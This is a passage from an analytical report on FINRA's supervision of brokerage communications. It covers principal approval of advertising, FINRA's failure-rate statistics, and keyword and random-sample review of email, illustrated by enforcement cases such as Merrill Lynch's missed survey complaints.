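If FINRA finds that a firm has departed from the standards, it can require the firm to file all its communications at least 10 business days before first use, or only those about a particular type of security or service. The order can extend to institutional communications, which firms ordinarily do not file. FINRA must tell the firm in writing what to file and for how long. The requirement takes effect 21 calendar days after that notice, and the firm can request a hearing before then.

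Such an order adds an outside reviewer between the principal's approval and publication. The safeguard is limited, though, because the clause, unlike the one on self-made rankings, does not expressly require the firm to wait for FINRA's letter. FINRA took an average of 17 business days to review advance filings in 2025, so the 10 days could pass before the letter arrived. The firm could then use the piece, but it would take a considerable risk with a regulator that had already found it at fault.

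New firms have a similar duty to file widely published material in advance, but it lasts only for the year after they join FINRA, and many don't file anything for months. Of 339 firms that joined between 2023 and 2025, 153 filed at least one such piece. Some of the other 186 may have had nothing to publish, and others had not yet completed their first year. The firms that filed first did so an average of 111 business days after joining. A year has about 250 business days, so FINRA reads their advertising in advance for little more than half of it. FINRA proposes to start the year at the first filing instead.

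### How much work approval takes

There is little public evidence on how long principals take to review a draft, how many of them a firm employs or how often they return a draft to its writer. FINRA's filing counts offer an indirect measure of the workload. Between 2023 and 2025, 593 firms made 177,399 required filings. The average was 299 per firm, but half of the firms filed eight or fewer. The other half averaged about 590 each, or almost 200 a year. Principals at those firms approve more than that, because many retail communications need approval but not filing.

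Approving communications could be a minor task at one firm and a full-time job for several people at another. A principal at a small firm may review too few advertisements to become good at it, while one at a large fund distributor may receive so many that they can't examine the sources for each.

Firms' comments on FINRA's proposals describe the strain of principal review but don't measure it. In *Matt Collins Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*, Collins points to how much content salespeople and outside parties can now create relative to the number of staff who review it. In *Sean Mannello Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*, Mannello, a senior advertising supervision principal at the brokerage firm Osaic, writes from experience that the rule often demands the same level of review for pieces that pose very different risks to investors.

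The Financial Services Institute, a trade group, complained that firms registered both as brokers and as investment advisers "face additional advertising review" for material about their advisory services, according to ThinkAdvisor's *BDs Demand a Revamp of These FINRA Rules* (2025). These commenters all want more flexible rules, so their complaints are not neutral evidence. Mannello's complaint is the most informative because it comes from someone who does the reviewing, but it gives no hours or staff numbers. In its own analysis, FINRA predicts that its proposal would save principals time but does not estimate how much.

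Under that proposal, each firm would decide which categories of retail communication a principal must approve before use. It would consider factors such as the product's complexity, the writer's qualifications, the use of performance figures and past problems with similar material. For the remaining categories, it would have to train its staff, monitor what they publish and keep evidence of both. Research reports for retail investors would still need approval in advance. The comment period closed on 11 September 2026.

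Collins supports the idea but points out that if a salesperson produces a long series of podcasts, the firm may not know which episodes are risky until someone has listened to them. Collins asks whether the firm must review every episode to classify it or can rely on a sample. FINRA's factors help only partly, because a firm can tell in advance who is speaking and what product the series covers, but not whether the speaker will promise a return.

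### Where the procedure can fail by design

The procedure starts when a writer submits a draft, so it cannot catch material that nobody submits. A salesperson may advertise from a personal account, or skip review after deciding that a post is interactive or that a newsletter promotes nothing. The archive contains only what the firm knows about, so the firm has to search elsewhere for the rest, for example by comparing its employees' public web pages with its list of approvals.

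A template can fail when someone adds a new claim to a part of the text that reviewers have learned to skim. For example, a quarterly fact sheet may report that the fund gained as interest rates fell. If the writer adds that the fund is well placed to keep gaining, that is a prediction, and the firm can no longer rely on the filing exclusion for templates. FINRA will see the sentence only if someone at the firm notices the prediction and files the new version.

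A communication can also become false without any new wording. Suppose a fact sheet says that a fund's payments have risen every year, which was true when the firm first filed it. The fund later cuts its payments, and the next version updates the figures but keeps the sentence. The exclusion allows each change to the sheet, but the sentence is now false. A principal who checks only the changes will compare the new figures with their source and approve them. To find the error, the principal has to reread the unchanged text against the new figures.

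A principal who lacks the source data depends on the writer's account of the facts, and FINRA's analyst usually depends on the firm's account. Neither reviewer then has independent information about whether the piece is complete, and adding a third who sees only the same page would not help much. A firm would do better to require supporting documents at submission and let the principal question the people who hold the underlying data, such as the fund's accountants or portfolio managers.

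Deadlines make it harder for a principal to insist on a careful review. A fund's figures are most useful to its marketers when they are new, and a campaign may have to meet a printing or conference date that the principal did not choose. Rule 2210 sets no minimum time for a review, and the name and date in the archive don't show how long the principal spent on it. Most filings reach FINRA after first use, so usually nobody outside the firm can delay a hurried approval. How often deadlines cause errors is unknown. A firm could investigate by recording when each draft arrived and when the principal approved it, then comparing the faults FINRA found in quick and slow approvals. It would need to compare pieces of similar difficulty, because principals probably approve the simplest ones fastest.

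## How often approved communications fail FINRA's second reading

FINRA's review letters are the best public evidence of how much principals fail to stop, because any violation a FINRA analyst finds is one that a principal has already missed or let through. *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (FINRA, 2026) reports that about one in ten of the 177,399 pieces that firms had to file and FINRA staff reviewed between 2023 and 2025 was noncompliant.

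| Filings, 2023 to 2025 | Pieces | Noncompliant | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pieces filed after first use | 172,898 | about 17,300 | 10% |
| Ordinary fund advertising, filed after first use | 150,295 | 14,479 | 9.6% |
| All pieces filed before first use | 4,501 | about 1,080 | 24% |
| Pieces from firms in their first year | 1,295 | 889 | 69% |
| Fund advertising with self-made rankings or comparisons | 1,315 | 176 | 13% |

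The last two rows are part of the 4,501 advance filings. FINRA gives only rounded percentages for the two totals, so their failure counts are approximate.

### New firms and the rate for advance filings

New firms account for most of the gap between the 24 percent failure rate for advance filings and the 10 percent rate for pieces filed after use. They submitted 29 percent of the advance filings but accounted for 889 of the roughly 1,080 failures, about four-fifths. Without them, the failure rate for advance filings drops to about 6 percent, lower than the rate for pieces filed after use. The gap therefore does not by itself show that principals take less care when FINRA will read a piece before the public does.

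The 153 new firms filed an average of between eight and nine pieces per firm, and nearly six per firm failed. Inexperience is one likely reason, and the kind of material is another. A new firm must file everything it publishes widely, including its website, while an established firm mostly files advertising for funds and a few other products. An established firm's website might fail just as often if the firm had to file it. Some principals at new firms may also approve doubtful drafts because they expect FINRA to correct them. The published figures can't separate these explanations. FINRA takes the high failure rate as a sign that reviewing first-year filings is worthwhile, which is reasonable whichever explanation is right.

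FINRA describes the 13 percent failure rate for pieces with self-made rankings as relatively low, in support of its proposal to let firms file them after use. It compares that rate with the 24 percent for all advance filings, which is high mainly because of new firms. Ordinary fund advertising, which failed 9.6 percent of the time, is a closer comparison. Pieces with self-made rankings failed about 40 percent more often than that.

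If the two groups don't overlap, another 1,891 advance filings belong to neither. At most 2 percent of them failed. FINRA does not say what they were, but they must include any communications about security futures that firms filed. The advance filings are too mixed for their overall rate to describe any particular kind of firm.

### What the 10 percent covers

FINRA counts a piece as "noncompliant" if it is not fully compliant, whether the fault is substantive or technical. A print advertisement that gives a fund's expense ratio outside the prescribed box counts the same as one that guarantees a profit. FINRA does not publish a breakdown, but it reports that its staff commonly raise false or misleading language, inadequate risk disclosure and the presentation of performance, so many of the failures are probably substantive. It is unknown how many are subtle, meaning that the text alone is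 not enough to establish them.

The figures include only mandatory filings. About 87 percent of the pieces filed after first use were ordinary fund advertising. For the rest, which covered products such as variable insurance and structured products, the rounded totals imply a failure rate between 9 and 16 percent. An established firm generally doesn't have to file an advertisement for its brokerage accounts or a post recommending a single share, so these data don't show how often such material fails.

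Voluntary filings seem to fail more often than mandatory ones. In its announcement about revised communications, FINRA said it reviews more than 70,000 retail communications a year and sends roughly 9,000 letters asking for revisions, a rate of about 13 percent. Mandatory filings averaged about 59,000 a year, and about 6,100 of them failed. The difference between the two sets of figures suggests that perhaps a quarter of voluntary filings needed revision, but this estimate is rough because the announcement's figures are round numbers and may cover a different period. Firms may volunteer the pieces they are least sure about.

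Large filers also account for most of the filings. The median firm filed eight pieces in three years, so the less active half of the 593 firms filed at most about 2,400, just over 1 percent of the total. If 60 percent of those had failed instead of 10 percent, the overall rate would have risen by less than one percentage point. The 10 percent rate therefore mainly reflects firms that file advertising routinely, and a small firm's rate could be very different.

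Older figures are similar in size. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2011 that about 14 percent of the fund material filed between 2006 and 2010 needed revision. FINRA rejected less than 1 percent outright. A FINRA official attributed the low rates to firms' long experience of filing and to principals' approval. In FINRA's podcast episode *Compliance and Communication* (2024), Ira Gluck of the Advertising Regulation Department gave a rate of about 8 percent for all products before November 2022. The three figures cover different sets of filings and may use different definitions of failure, so they are weak evidence of a trend.

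Compliance is also an imperfect measure of whether an advertisement misleads. GAO describes an experiment by Mercer, Palmiter and Taha, who showed about 550 people mock fund advertisements with different warnings. The SEC's required warning, which includes the statement that past performance does not guarantee future results, did not reduce people's expectations of the fund or their willingness to invest. A stronger warning, that high returns generally do not persist, made people more likely to disregard the advertised performance. An analyst could correctly pass an advertisement with the required warning even though many readers would still expect the past return to recur.

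### How reliable FINRA's analysts are

The published rates count only the faults that FINRA's analysts noticed. According to GAO, about 25 analysts reviewed communications in 2011, and each handled 250 to 300 pieces a month. In a month of 21 eight-hour days, that leaves 34 to 40 minutes per piece if the analyst does nothing else. The analysts worked from a checklist of rules. They verified rankings and ratings from outside services, but relied on the firm's performance figures without recalculating them.

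An analyst working this way would see that the Alder Ridge advertisement lacked an expense ratio, but not that Marlow's salespeople had picked the clients in its survey. FINRA's staffing and methods may have changed since 2011, and it is now exploring the use of AI in its reviews, but faster reading would not reveal facts that the firm never submitted.

There appears to be no public figure for how often two FINRA analysts agree about the same piece. The closest evidence comes from GAO's interviews with 18 fund companies. Representatives of many of these companies said that FINRA's comments were sometimes inconsistent. They said they had made minor updates to a piece that FINRA had already found compliant, refiled it and received comments on unchanged text. In some cases, a different analyst had taken over the firm's filings. Some representatives accepted that standards such as "fair" and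 "balanced" leave room for judgement.

These accounts show that analysts sometimes disagree, but not how often. A firm is more likely to remember an unexpected objection than a second favourable letter. Some apparent disagreements may also have been changes in the standard. For example, FINRA decided that back-tested returns were misleading and began telling firms so in individual review letters, without publishing guidance. An old brochure containing such returns could pass one year and fail the next, even if both analysts correctly applied the interpretation in force at the time.

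FINRA supervisors reviewed everything that new analysts did, checked each of the other analysts' work monthly, and saw about 12 percent of all material in 2009 and 2010. Analysts also had to take any piece that touched on a "watch list" of current concerns to a supervisor before sending a letter. Records of these checks could show how often supervisors and analysts agreed, if supervisors noted their own verdict before seeing the analyst's. The SEC also examined samples of the reviews, but as of 2011 it had not done so since 2006. In a separate report, GAO found that the SEC had inspected the advertising programme less often than planned.

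GAO came close to measuring how many violations FINRA misses. It drew a random sample of 300 from about 71,000 pieces of fund advertising that FINRA had found compliant. It used the sample to study content, and estimated, for instance, that 9 percent of the advertisements focused mainly on performance. If experts in the rules had reviewed the same 300 pieces from scratch, with access to the firms' supporting documents, they could have estimated what share of the pieces FINRA passes violate the rules.

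Complaints from investors are a poor substitute for such a test. Over 17 months between 2009 and 2011, the SEC and FINRA received more than 50,000 complaints and inquiries, only three of which appeared to involve misleading fund advertisements. GAO took this as a sign that investors were not encountering misleading advertisements. Yet FINRA asked for revisions to about one filing in seven in those years. Some of the faults FINRA found were no doubt technical or corrected before use, but investors are unlikely to complain about an omission they don't know of, such as the one in the Fact Card.

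A short calculation shows how much errors by FINRA's analysts could matter. Let *e* be the true share of approved pieces that violate the standard, *d* the analysts' own catch rate and *g* their false alarm rate. The share they report as noncompliant is then

*r* = *ed* + (1 − *e*)*g*.

If FINRA's analysts catch half of the violating pieces and never flag an acceptable one, a reported violation rate of 10 percent means a true rate of 20 percent. If they catch every violation but also flag 5 percent of the acceptable pieces, the same reported rate means a true rate of about 5 percent. The reported rate may be roughly right for faults visible in the text, but it is probably too low for faults that can be found only with outside facts, which the analysts rarely have.

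### Why an escape rate does not reveal a catch rate

Even if FINRA's analysts made no mistakes, their figures would not show how good principals are at finding violations. The analysts see only what principals approved, so they can't tell how many violations the principals removed.

Let *p* again be the share of drafts that violate the standard and *c* the catch rate. Suppose the firm fully corrects every violating draft the principal catches and then publishes everything. The violations left are the ones the principal missed, so the escape rate is

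*e* = *p*(1 − *c*), which gives *c* = 1 − *e*/*p*.

If the firm instead drops every violating draft the principal catches, and the principal flags no acceptable ones, the general formula for the escape rate simplifies to

*e* = *p*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *pc*).

The table shows the catch rates that would produce an escape rate of 10 percent.

| Share of drafts that violate the standard | Catch rate if the firm corrects drafts | Catch rate if the firm drops drafts |
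|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 50% | 56% |
| 50% | 80% | 89% |

FINRA would report 10 percent in every row, even though the principals stop no violations in the first row and most of them in the last. Nobody outside the firms knows which row is closest to the truth.

The comparison between new and established firms has the same weakness. Suppose 80 percent of new firms' drafts violate the standard, but only 12 percent of established firms' drafts do. If firms correct what their principals find, escape rates of 69 and 10 percent imply that principals catch about 14 percent of violating drafts at new firms and 17 percent at established ones. The principals would then be almost equally poor at catching violations, and nearly all of the difference in escape rates would come from the drafts. Similarly, if a firm's failure rate falls from 14 to 10 percent, its principals may have improved,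 or its writers may have learned what FINRA objects to.

A very high escape rate does, however, limit how high the catch rate can be. If firms correct faulty drafts rather than dropping them, the catch rate cannot exceed 1 − *e*, the value it would have if every draft violated the standard. For established firms this limit is about 90 percent, which rules out very little. For new firms it is 31 percent, so their principals fully corrected fewer than a third of the faulty drafts. The limit does not hold for firms that drop many drafts, because a principal who discarded most of the bad ones could have a high catch rate and still approve a batch in which most pieces fail.

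These calculations treat each piece as either violating or acceptable. But a draft can contain several faults, and one remaining fault is enough for FINRA to call it noncompliant. Suppose a principal has a 90 percent chance of finding any given fault, independently of the others. The chance of finding all four faults in a draft is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. For a draft with nine faults, like the Alder Ridge advertisement, it is about 39 percent. Principals at new firms may therefore find many faults and still approve pieces that fail.

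A firm could estimate *p* by having an expert read a random sample of drafts before the principal sees them. It could also measure the catch rate directly by planting errors in drafts. FINRA can do neither from the filings alone, because it receives them after the principal has reviewed them.

### The review of crypto communications

FINRA (2024) found a much higher failure rate in a targeted review of advertising for crypto assets, such as digital currencies and tokens. It examined more than 500 retail communications and found potential substantive violations in about 70 percent of them. The review concentrated on substantive faults, while the 10 percent rate for ordinary filings also includes technical ones, so the gap is even larger than it looks.

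Some of the communications falsely implied that crypto assets worked like cash. Others compared them with shares without a sound basis, or did not make clear whether the brokerage firm or an affiliated company was offering them. Several faults concerned the Securities Investor Protection Corporation, which works to restore customers' cash and securities if a brokerage firm fails. Some communications suggested that it protected crypto assets, which it generally does not. A reviewer who knew the law could have caught a plain claim of such protection from the text. To see that an app had confused the two companies, the reviewer would also have needed to know what each one sold.

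FINRA chose to review crypto communications because it expected to find problems. Before the review, about 40 percent of the crypto communications that firms filed were noncompliant, according to Gluck in FINRA's podcast, compared with the 8 percent for all products. Such checks generally target areas of concern, according to FINRA's *About the Advertising Regulation Department*, so their results will usually be worse than those from a random sample of all advertising.

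The sample does not represent crypto advertising either. FINRA selected 17 firms whose crypto business was likely to involve retail investors and asked for everything they had distributed between July and September 2022. It left out firms it was already in contact with about crypto communications. Those firms might have been the worst offenders, or they might have improved after hearing from FINRA, so the direction of any bias is unclear. Six firms had no relevant material or had never gone ahead with their plans, and the other 11 supplied all the communications.

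A handful of firms distributed most of the potentially violating pieces, according to FINRA's press release, so the review is closer to a study of 11 firms than to one of 500 independent advertisements. Suppose, for illustration, that three firms sent in 400 pieces, of which 80 percent were faulty, and the other eight sent in 100, of which 30 percent were faulty. Overall, 70 percent of the 500 pieces would be faulty, but the average of the 11 firms' rates would be only about 44 percent. One misleading sentence that a firm repeats in a hundred emails would also count a hundred times.

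It is also unclear how many of these pieces a principal had approved. FINRA asked the firms about this, but neither its written update nor the podcast reports the answer. Some firms had thought the rule did not cover their crypto communications. FINRA disagreed in many of those cases, for example where a firm had sent the material to its brokerage customers or required a brokerage account for crypto trading. The 70 percent may therefore combine violations that principals missed with violations in material that no principal read. Only the first kind is evidence of how well principals review, so the figure can't be used as an escape rate.

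The review supports the narrower conclusion that a firm's usual failure rate poorly predicts its failure rate in a new line of business. In 2010 FINRA saw a similar problem at 19 firms that sold products resembling exchange-traded funds but not registered as investment companies. According to GAO, the firms' advertisements did not adequately balance risks and benefits. Writers and principals who know how to describe a stock fund may not know which facts buyers of an unfamiliar product need.

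### How long a faulty piece stays in use

Most filings reach FINRA after first use, so its response time affects how many investors rely on a faulty piece. Its reviews have become much faster. The table gives review times in business days, from FINRA's notice.

| Review time in business days | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed after first use: average | 38 | 25 | 15 |
| Filed after first use: median | 38 | 20 | 14 |
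| Filed after first use: 75th percentile | 51 | 31 | 19 |
| Filed before first use: average | 40 | 29 | 17 |
| Filed before first use: median | 34 | 24 | 13 |
| Filed before first use: 75th percentile | 66 | 43 | 22 |

In 2025, a firm that filed a communication on the day of first use would have waited three weeks for an average review. If it took the full 10 business days to file, the communication would have been in use for 25 business days, or five weeks, before the letter arrived. In 2023, it would have been in use for 48 business days, or nearly ten weeks. For the slowest quarter of reviews in 2025, a communication filed at the deadline would have been in use for almost six weeks or more.

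The Van Kampen fund raised about $109 million in six weeks. If the money had come in at a steady pace, investors would have put in about $90 million before a letter arrived after five weeks. These times may understate the delay for noncompliant filings, since an analyst who finds a violation has to explain it and may need to consult a supervisor. FINRA does not publish separate times for compliant and noncompliant filings.

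Even advance filing may not prevent such exposure. The median advance review in 2025 took 13 business days, so a new firm that published as soon as its 10 days were up would often not yet have had FINRA's comments, even though new firms had the highest failure rate.

If FINRA's analyst also misses the violation, the firm receives a favourable letter and can keep using the piece.

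## Keyword flags and random samples

A principal's approval covers only part of what a brokerage firm's employees write. Salespeople also send emails and chat messages to individual customers, and employees write to one another about the firm's business. A large firm can produce millions of these messages, too many for a principal to approve one by one. Firms instead search them for suspicious words, read a random sample, or do both. They often do this after a message has gone out, when it's too late to do more than correct a violation.

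Until 1998, firms had to review all of their salespeople's correspondence about soliciting or carrying out securities transactions. Email made that impractical, and firms have since been free to design a review procedure that suits their business, according to FINRA's 2007 guidance on reviewing electronic messages, *Regulatory Notice 07-59*.

### What Rule 3110 requires

Paragraph (b)(4) of FINRA's *3110. Supervision* currently requires a firm to have written procedures for reviewing its correspondence and its internal messages about the securities business. The review of correspondence must identify customer complaints, instructions, funds and securities, and any message on a subject that another rule requires the firm to review. The review of internal messages must identify only the last of these. A registered principal must conduct the reviews and keep written evidence of them. Five notes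 to the rule, which FINRA calls supplementary material, give the details.

| Note | Content |
|---|---|
| .05 | A firm may concentrate its review of transactions on the areas of greatest risk. |
| .06 | A firm may also use risk to decide how much to review of the messages that fall outside the required subjects. If it relies on training and follow-up instead of reading all correspondence in advance, it must document the training. |
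| .07 | The record must identify the reviewer, the message, the date and any action the firm took on a significant problem. |
| .08 | A principal may delegate reading to unregistered staff but remains responsible for it. |
| .09 | The firm must keep the messages, and its records must show who wrote and who reviewed outgoing correspondence. |

Note .07 adds that "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review". But under FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 14-10* (2014), a message that a search tool does not select for further review can still count as reviewed if the tool records that it checked the message. An email can therefore count as reviewed because a program searched it for two dozen phrases, even if no employee read it. A firm could truthfully report that it reviews all of its email when its staff read 2 percent of it. The supervising principal, though, is responsible for any deficiency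 in the search criteria that makes the system unreasonable.

### How a keyword list works

A keyword list, or lexicon, contains words and phrases that may signal a problem. Software searches every message for them and sends any message with a match to a reviewer. FINRA's 2007 notice lets the firm choose the words but recommends a list that reflects the firm's size, business, customers and location, including industry jargon and foreign languages where needed. The firm should be able to add and remove terms and search attachments. It should also be able to restrict access to the list, because a salesperson who knows the words can avoid them. The firm should check periodically whether the list works.

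Some keywords match almost every email, so a list containing them misses almost nothing but doesn't help a reviewer decide what to read. Many firms end their emails with a disclaimer that they do not guarantee something, so a search for "guarantee" flags every message unless the software ignores the disclaimer. FINRA (2023) found that OFG Financial Services, a firm in Kansas, had put its own name on its list, and that the name appeared in virtually all of its emails.

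The notice also describes ways to evade a keyword list. The tools of 2007 could not read encrypted or password-protected files, and a salesperson could send text as a picture. FINRA therefore suggests combining keywords with random samples, which do not depend on the words in a message. But the firm decides which terms to use, how many matches to read, what percentage of messages to sample and how soon to read them. A firm that decides not to read every match should record why. The notice sets no minimum percentage but requires the amount to be reasonable for the firm's circumstances.

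### The Merrill Lynch survey responses

Merrill Lynch's June 2026 settlement with FINRA provides a rare measurement of a keyword list's performance. Merrill invited customers who had phoned its support centres to complete a survey with space for written comments. Some of the comments were complaints, and firms must report statistics on written complaints to FINRA. Merrill's software flagged a comment as a "potential complaint" only if it matched the keyword list.

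The keyword list was poorly suited to finding brokerage complaints. According to FINRA (2026), it was originally used for consumer banking products, and Merrill generally used a different list to search its electronic communications for brokerage complaints. A banking list might include "overdraft", for example, but no phrase a customer would use about a delayed share transfer.

According to Nicholson's *Mismatched Compliance Lexicon Led to Thousands of Unreported Complaints at Merrill Lynch*, Merrill received more than 220,000 written responses in 2023, reported 2,423 complaints on time, and failed to report more than 1,600 others. The whole process therefore caught at most about 60 percent of complaints (2,423 of 4,023). The rate would be lower if Merrill's later search of the 2023 responses, which found the missed complaints, also overlooked some.

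More than 85 percent of the missed complaints had no flag. The software flagged the rest, at most about 240, but the firm still failed to report them. If every reported complaint also had a flag, the list flagged about 2,660 of the 4,023 complaints, or 66 percent. That is the maximum, since employees may have recognised some of the reported complaints without a flag. Nicholson writes that nobody reviewed unflagged responses for complaints. FINRA is less absolute in its summary, writing that Merrill's guidance to staff was clearer on how to identify a complaint when a flag was present.

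The errors were hard to notice because complaints were rare. About 1.8 percent of all responses were complaints, as were about 0.7 percent of the responses Merrill did not report. A manager who read a few dozen unreported responses would probably have found nothing wrong, even though the process missed at least four complaints in ten. The failure lasted from January 2018 to December 2023. Merrill discovered and disclosed it, dropped the comment field in January 2024 and paid a $225,000 fine.

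The 60 percent figure comes from complaints rather than advertisements, so it does not estimate the share of misleading sales messages that a keyword list catches. Most of the unreported complaints were about service, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Censures Firm for Unreported Call-Center Complaints*. An employee reading such a comment can usually tell that it is a complaint, and the customer has no reason to disguise it. A misleading sales message, however, may contain no unusual words for a keyword list to flag.

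In the Alder Ridge advertisement, a keyword list might flag "never have to worry", and a reviewer would then read the whole text and might question its other claims. If the writer removed that sentence, the list would probably miss "pays a steady 7% income" and "nine in ten of our clients", which would still be misleading. A keyword list would probably catch a smaller share of subtle violations than of complaints, though there appears to be no public measurement of this.

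### A list adjusted only to reduce false alarms

In an earlier case, Raymond James Financial Services paid a $2 million fine over its email review. FINRA found that the firm did not periodically test its keyword system during a nine-year period and was mainly concerned with reducing false alarms. Millions of emails escaped meaningful review. The firm also understaffed the team that read flagged emails, even as email volume grew.

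*FINRA Fine for Raymond James a Timely Reminder* (2019), an article by the surveillance software vendor Behavox, adds that Raymond James changed its keywords over the years only to reduce false alarms. Its main list was poorly suited to problems the firm should have expected, such as salespeople in financial distress, loans between salespeople and customers, and the promotion of penny stocks.

A firm can easily end up cutting terms from its keyword list because reviewers see false alarms every day and can identify the terms that cause them. They don't see the violations that the list misses, so nobody asks for new terms. An understaffed team has even more reason to want a shorter list. Each deletion may be sensible by itself, since a term that produces hundreds of false alarms for one violation may not be worth the time spent reviewing them. But the firm can judge whether a deletion is sensible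 only if it knows what share of violations it still catches, and it can't learn this from the flagged messages.

### How many messages a random sample needs

Let *p* be the share of messages that violate the standard. If a reviewer picks one message at random, the chance that it is acceptable is 1 − *p*. The chance that all of *n* randomly chosen messages are acceptable is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, provided the sample is small compared with the total. The chance that the sample contains at least one violation is therefore

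1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A random sample needs about 3/*p* messages to have a 95 percent chance of including a violation, where *p* is the share of all messages that contain one. If the reader spots only a share *s* of the violations in the sample, it takes about 3/(*ps*) messages to have the same chance of catching one. A reader who spots half of them needs twice as many messages.

| Share of messages that violate | Messages needed if the reader spots every violation | Messages needed if the reader spots half |
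|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 300 | about 600 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 6,000 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 60,000 |

Reading about 400 randomly chosen unreported responses from 2023 to Merrill's survey would have given a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missed complaint, if the reader knew what a reportable complaint was. One employee could have read that many short comments in a day or two.

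The same formula shows how little a clean sample proves. If a reviewer reads 100 random emails and finds no violations, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent. After 3,000 clean emails, it could still be as high as 0.1 percent, or 1,000 violations a year at a firm that sends a million emails annually.

The chance of detecting a problem depends mainly on the number of messages in the sample, not the percentage. If one in a thousand emails is a violation, a firm that reads 0.26 percent of a million emails reads 2,600 and has a 93 percent chance of including at least one violation. A firm that reads 10 percent of 1,000 emails reads only 100, and its chance is about 10 percent. A single percentage for all firms would have small firms review too few messages or large firms too many.

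Random sampling can reveal that a problem exists and how common it is, but it is a very weak way to stop individual violations. On average, a random sample contains the same share of the violations as of the messages. A firm that samples 5 percent of its email therefore catches about 5 percent of the violations if its readers make no mistakes, and about 2.5 percent if they spot half.

### How much firms sample

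There is little public data on the sampling rates firms use. CPA Practice Advisor, a trade publication for accountants, describes reviewing 5 to 10 percent as defensible, but not as a limit on what regulators expect a firm to find. It says that sampling became accepted because nobody could read everything, and that regulators never decided it was enough.

In most of the documented cases, FINRA objected. OFG reviewed 0.26 percent of its representatives' emails. Its written procedures did not give a sample size, and it read only a small fraction of the emails that its random sampling selected. FINRA (2022) says only that the investment bank H.C. Wainwright reviewed a "small percentage" of its emails. The bank often did so more than a year after an employee had sent or received the message, when a correction may have been of little use to the recipient.

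The settlement with Wilson-Davis, as quoted in BrokeAndBroker's *Sonny Corleone At the Toll Booth* (2019), describes the firm's email reviews from January to August 2013. Wilson-Davis had about 36 salespeople and dealt mostly in low-priced securities. Its chief compliance officer alternated weekly between reading 100 random emails and reading the emails that matched a list of 24 terms. FINRA found both methods unreasonable. Two of the terms produced the vast majority of the matches, at least one of them produced mostly false alarms, and most of the other terms matched too few emails. The random sample was too small and was drawn without regard to who had written the emails.

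In the BrokeAndBroker article, Bill Singer argues that the standard is circular because FINRA tells firms to sample a reasonable percentage, does not define reasonable, and then penalises a firm for choosing the wrong percentage. He also notes that the settlement omits how many problematic emails the firm missed and what a reasonable review would have found.

Both criticisms have merit. The settlement doesn't count missed violations, so it shows that FINRA objected to the procedure but not how badly the procedure performed. But the arithmetic supports FINRA's objection to the sample. If one email in a thousand was a violation, each sample of 100 had about a 10 percent chance of including one. If the 36 salespeople wrote equally often, a random sample of 100 would on average include no emails from two of them.

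FINRA could answer Singer's first complaint without prescribing a percentage by asking each firm to state the lowest violation rate it wants to detect and with what confidence, and then to sample accordingly. To detect a rate of one in a thousand with 95 percent confidence, a firm of any size would have to read about 3,000 messages, or all of its messages if it had fewer. The firm would still have to use judgement in choosing the rate, but an examiner could see that choice and challenge it.

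### Estimating what the keyword list misses

A random sample is most useful when the firm draws it from the messages that the keyword list did not flag. Suppose a firm has 100,000 messages. Reviewers read all 2,000 that the list flags and find 300 violations. They then read a random sample of 1,000 from the other 98,000 and find five more. That is 0.5 percent of the sample, so about 490 of the 98,000 unflagged messages should violate the standard.

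| | Flagged | Not flagged (estimated) | Total (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 300 | 490 | 790 |
| Acceptable | 1,700 | 97,510 | 99,210 |
| All messages | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The list therefore caught about 300 of 790 violations, or 38 percent. In general, if *F* is the number of violations among the flagged messages, *U* the number of unflagged messages, *m* the size of the sample and *k* the number of violations in it, then

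estimated catch rate = *F* / (*F* + *Uk*/*m*).

The estimate is rough because it depends on only five violations. Another sample of 1,000 might easily have contained three or eight. The 95 percent range for the violation rate among unflagged messages is about 0.16 to 1.16 percent, or 160 to 1,140 missed violations. That puts the catch rate between about 21 and 65 percent. The firm can be fairly sure that its list misses at least a third of the violations, and it could miss almost four-fifths.

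Reading four times as many messages makes the range only about half as wide. If the reviewers read 4,000 unflagged messages and found 20 violations, the estimate would still be 38 percent, with a range of about 28 to 50 percent. If they read 1,000 and found no violations, there could still be almost 300 among the unflagged messages, so the firm could not rule out that its keyword list misses nearly half of all violations.

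The table also shows how a firm that looks only at false alarms can miss more violations without noticing. Suppose the firm deletes the keywords that produced 1,000 of its 2,000 flags, and only 50 of those 1,000 messages were violations. The reviewers' work falls by half, and the share of flags that turn out to be violations rises from 15 to 25 percent. But the list catches only 250 of the estimated 790 violations, or 32 percent instead of 38. If the same happens every month, a manager who looks only at flagged messages will see a more accurate list, because the 50 additional misses can show up only in a sample of unflagged messages.

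Reviewers' mistakes can also affect the estimate. If reviewers spot only half of the violations in each group, the true numbers are 600 violations among the flagged messages and 980 among the others. The list's catch rate is still 38 percent, because reviewers miss the same share in both groups. But the list and the reviewers together find only 300 of the 1,580 violations, or 19 percent. If reviewers are more alert when a message has a flag, the estimate overstates the list's catch rate. A firm can reduce this problem by mixing the two groups and hiding the flags from reviewers.

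The estimate also covers only violations that the readers have enough information to recognise. A firm could not check 100,000 messages against account records and product data, but it could check a sample of 1,000, or at least the messages in the sample that make a factual claim. The estimate would then include some subtle violations that the keyword list and an ordinary reader would both miss.

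### Sampling riskier messages more heavily

FINRA's 2007 notice suggests that firms need not sample every employee at the same rate. For example, a salesperson with a disciplinary history may warrant a higher percentage. Reviewers then find more violations for the same amount of reading, but the sample gives a biased estimate of the firm's overall violation rate unless someone corrects for the different sampling rates.

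Suppose 8,000 of the 98,000 unflagged messages come from salespeople the firm considers risky, and 90,000 from everyone else. The firm reads 500 from each group. It finds 20 violations in the risky group and one in the other, for a total of 21, compared with five in the uniform sample of 1,000.

Risky salespeople wrote half of the sample but only about 8 percent of the unflagged messages. To correct for this, the firm weights each violation by the number of messages it represents. If the firm instead treated this as an ordinary random sample, it would conclude that 2.1 percent of unflagged messages violate the standard, and would estimate about 2,060 missed violations and a catch rate of only 13 percent.

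| Group | Messages | Read | Messages represented by each one read | Violations found | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky salespeople | 8,000 | 500 | 16 | 20 | 320 |
| Everyone else | 90,000 | 500 | 180 | 1 | 180 |
| Total | 98,000 | 1,000 | | 21 | 500 |

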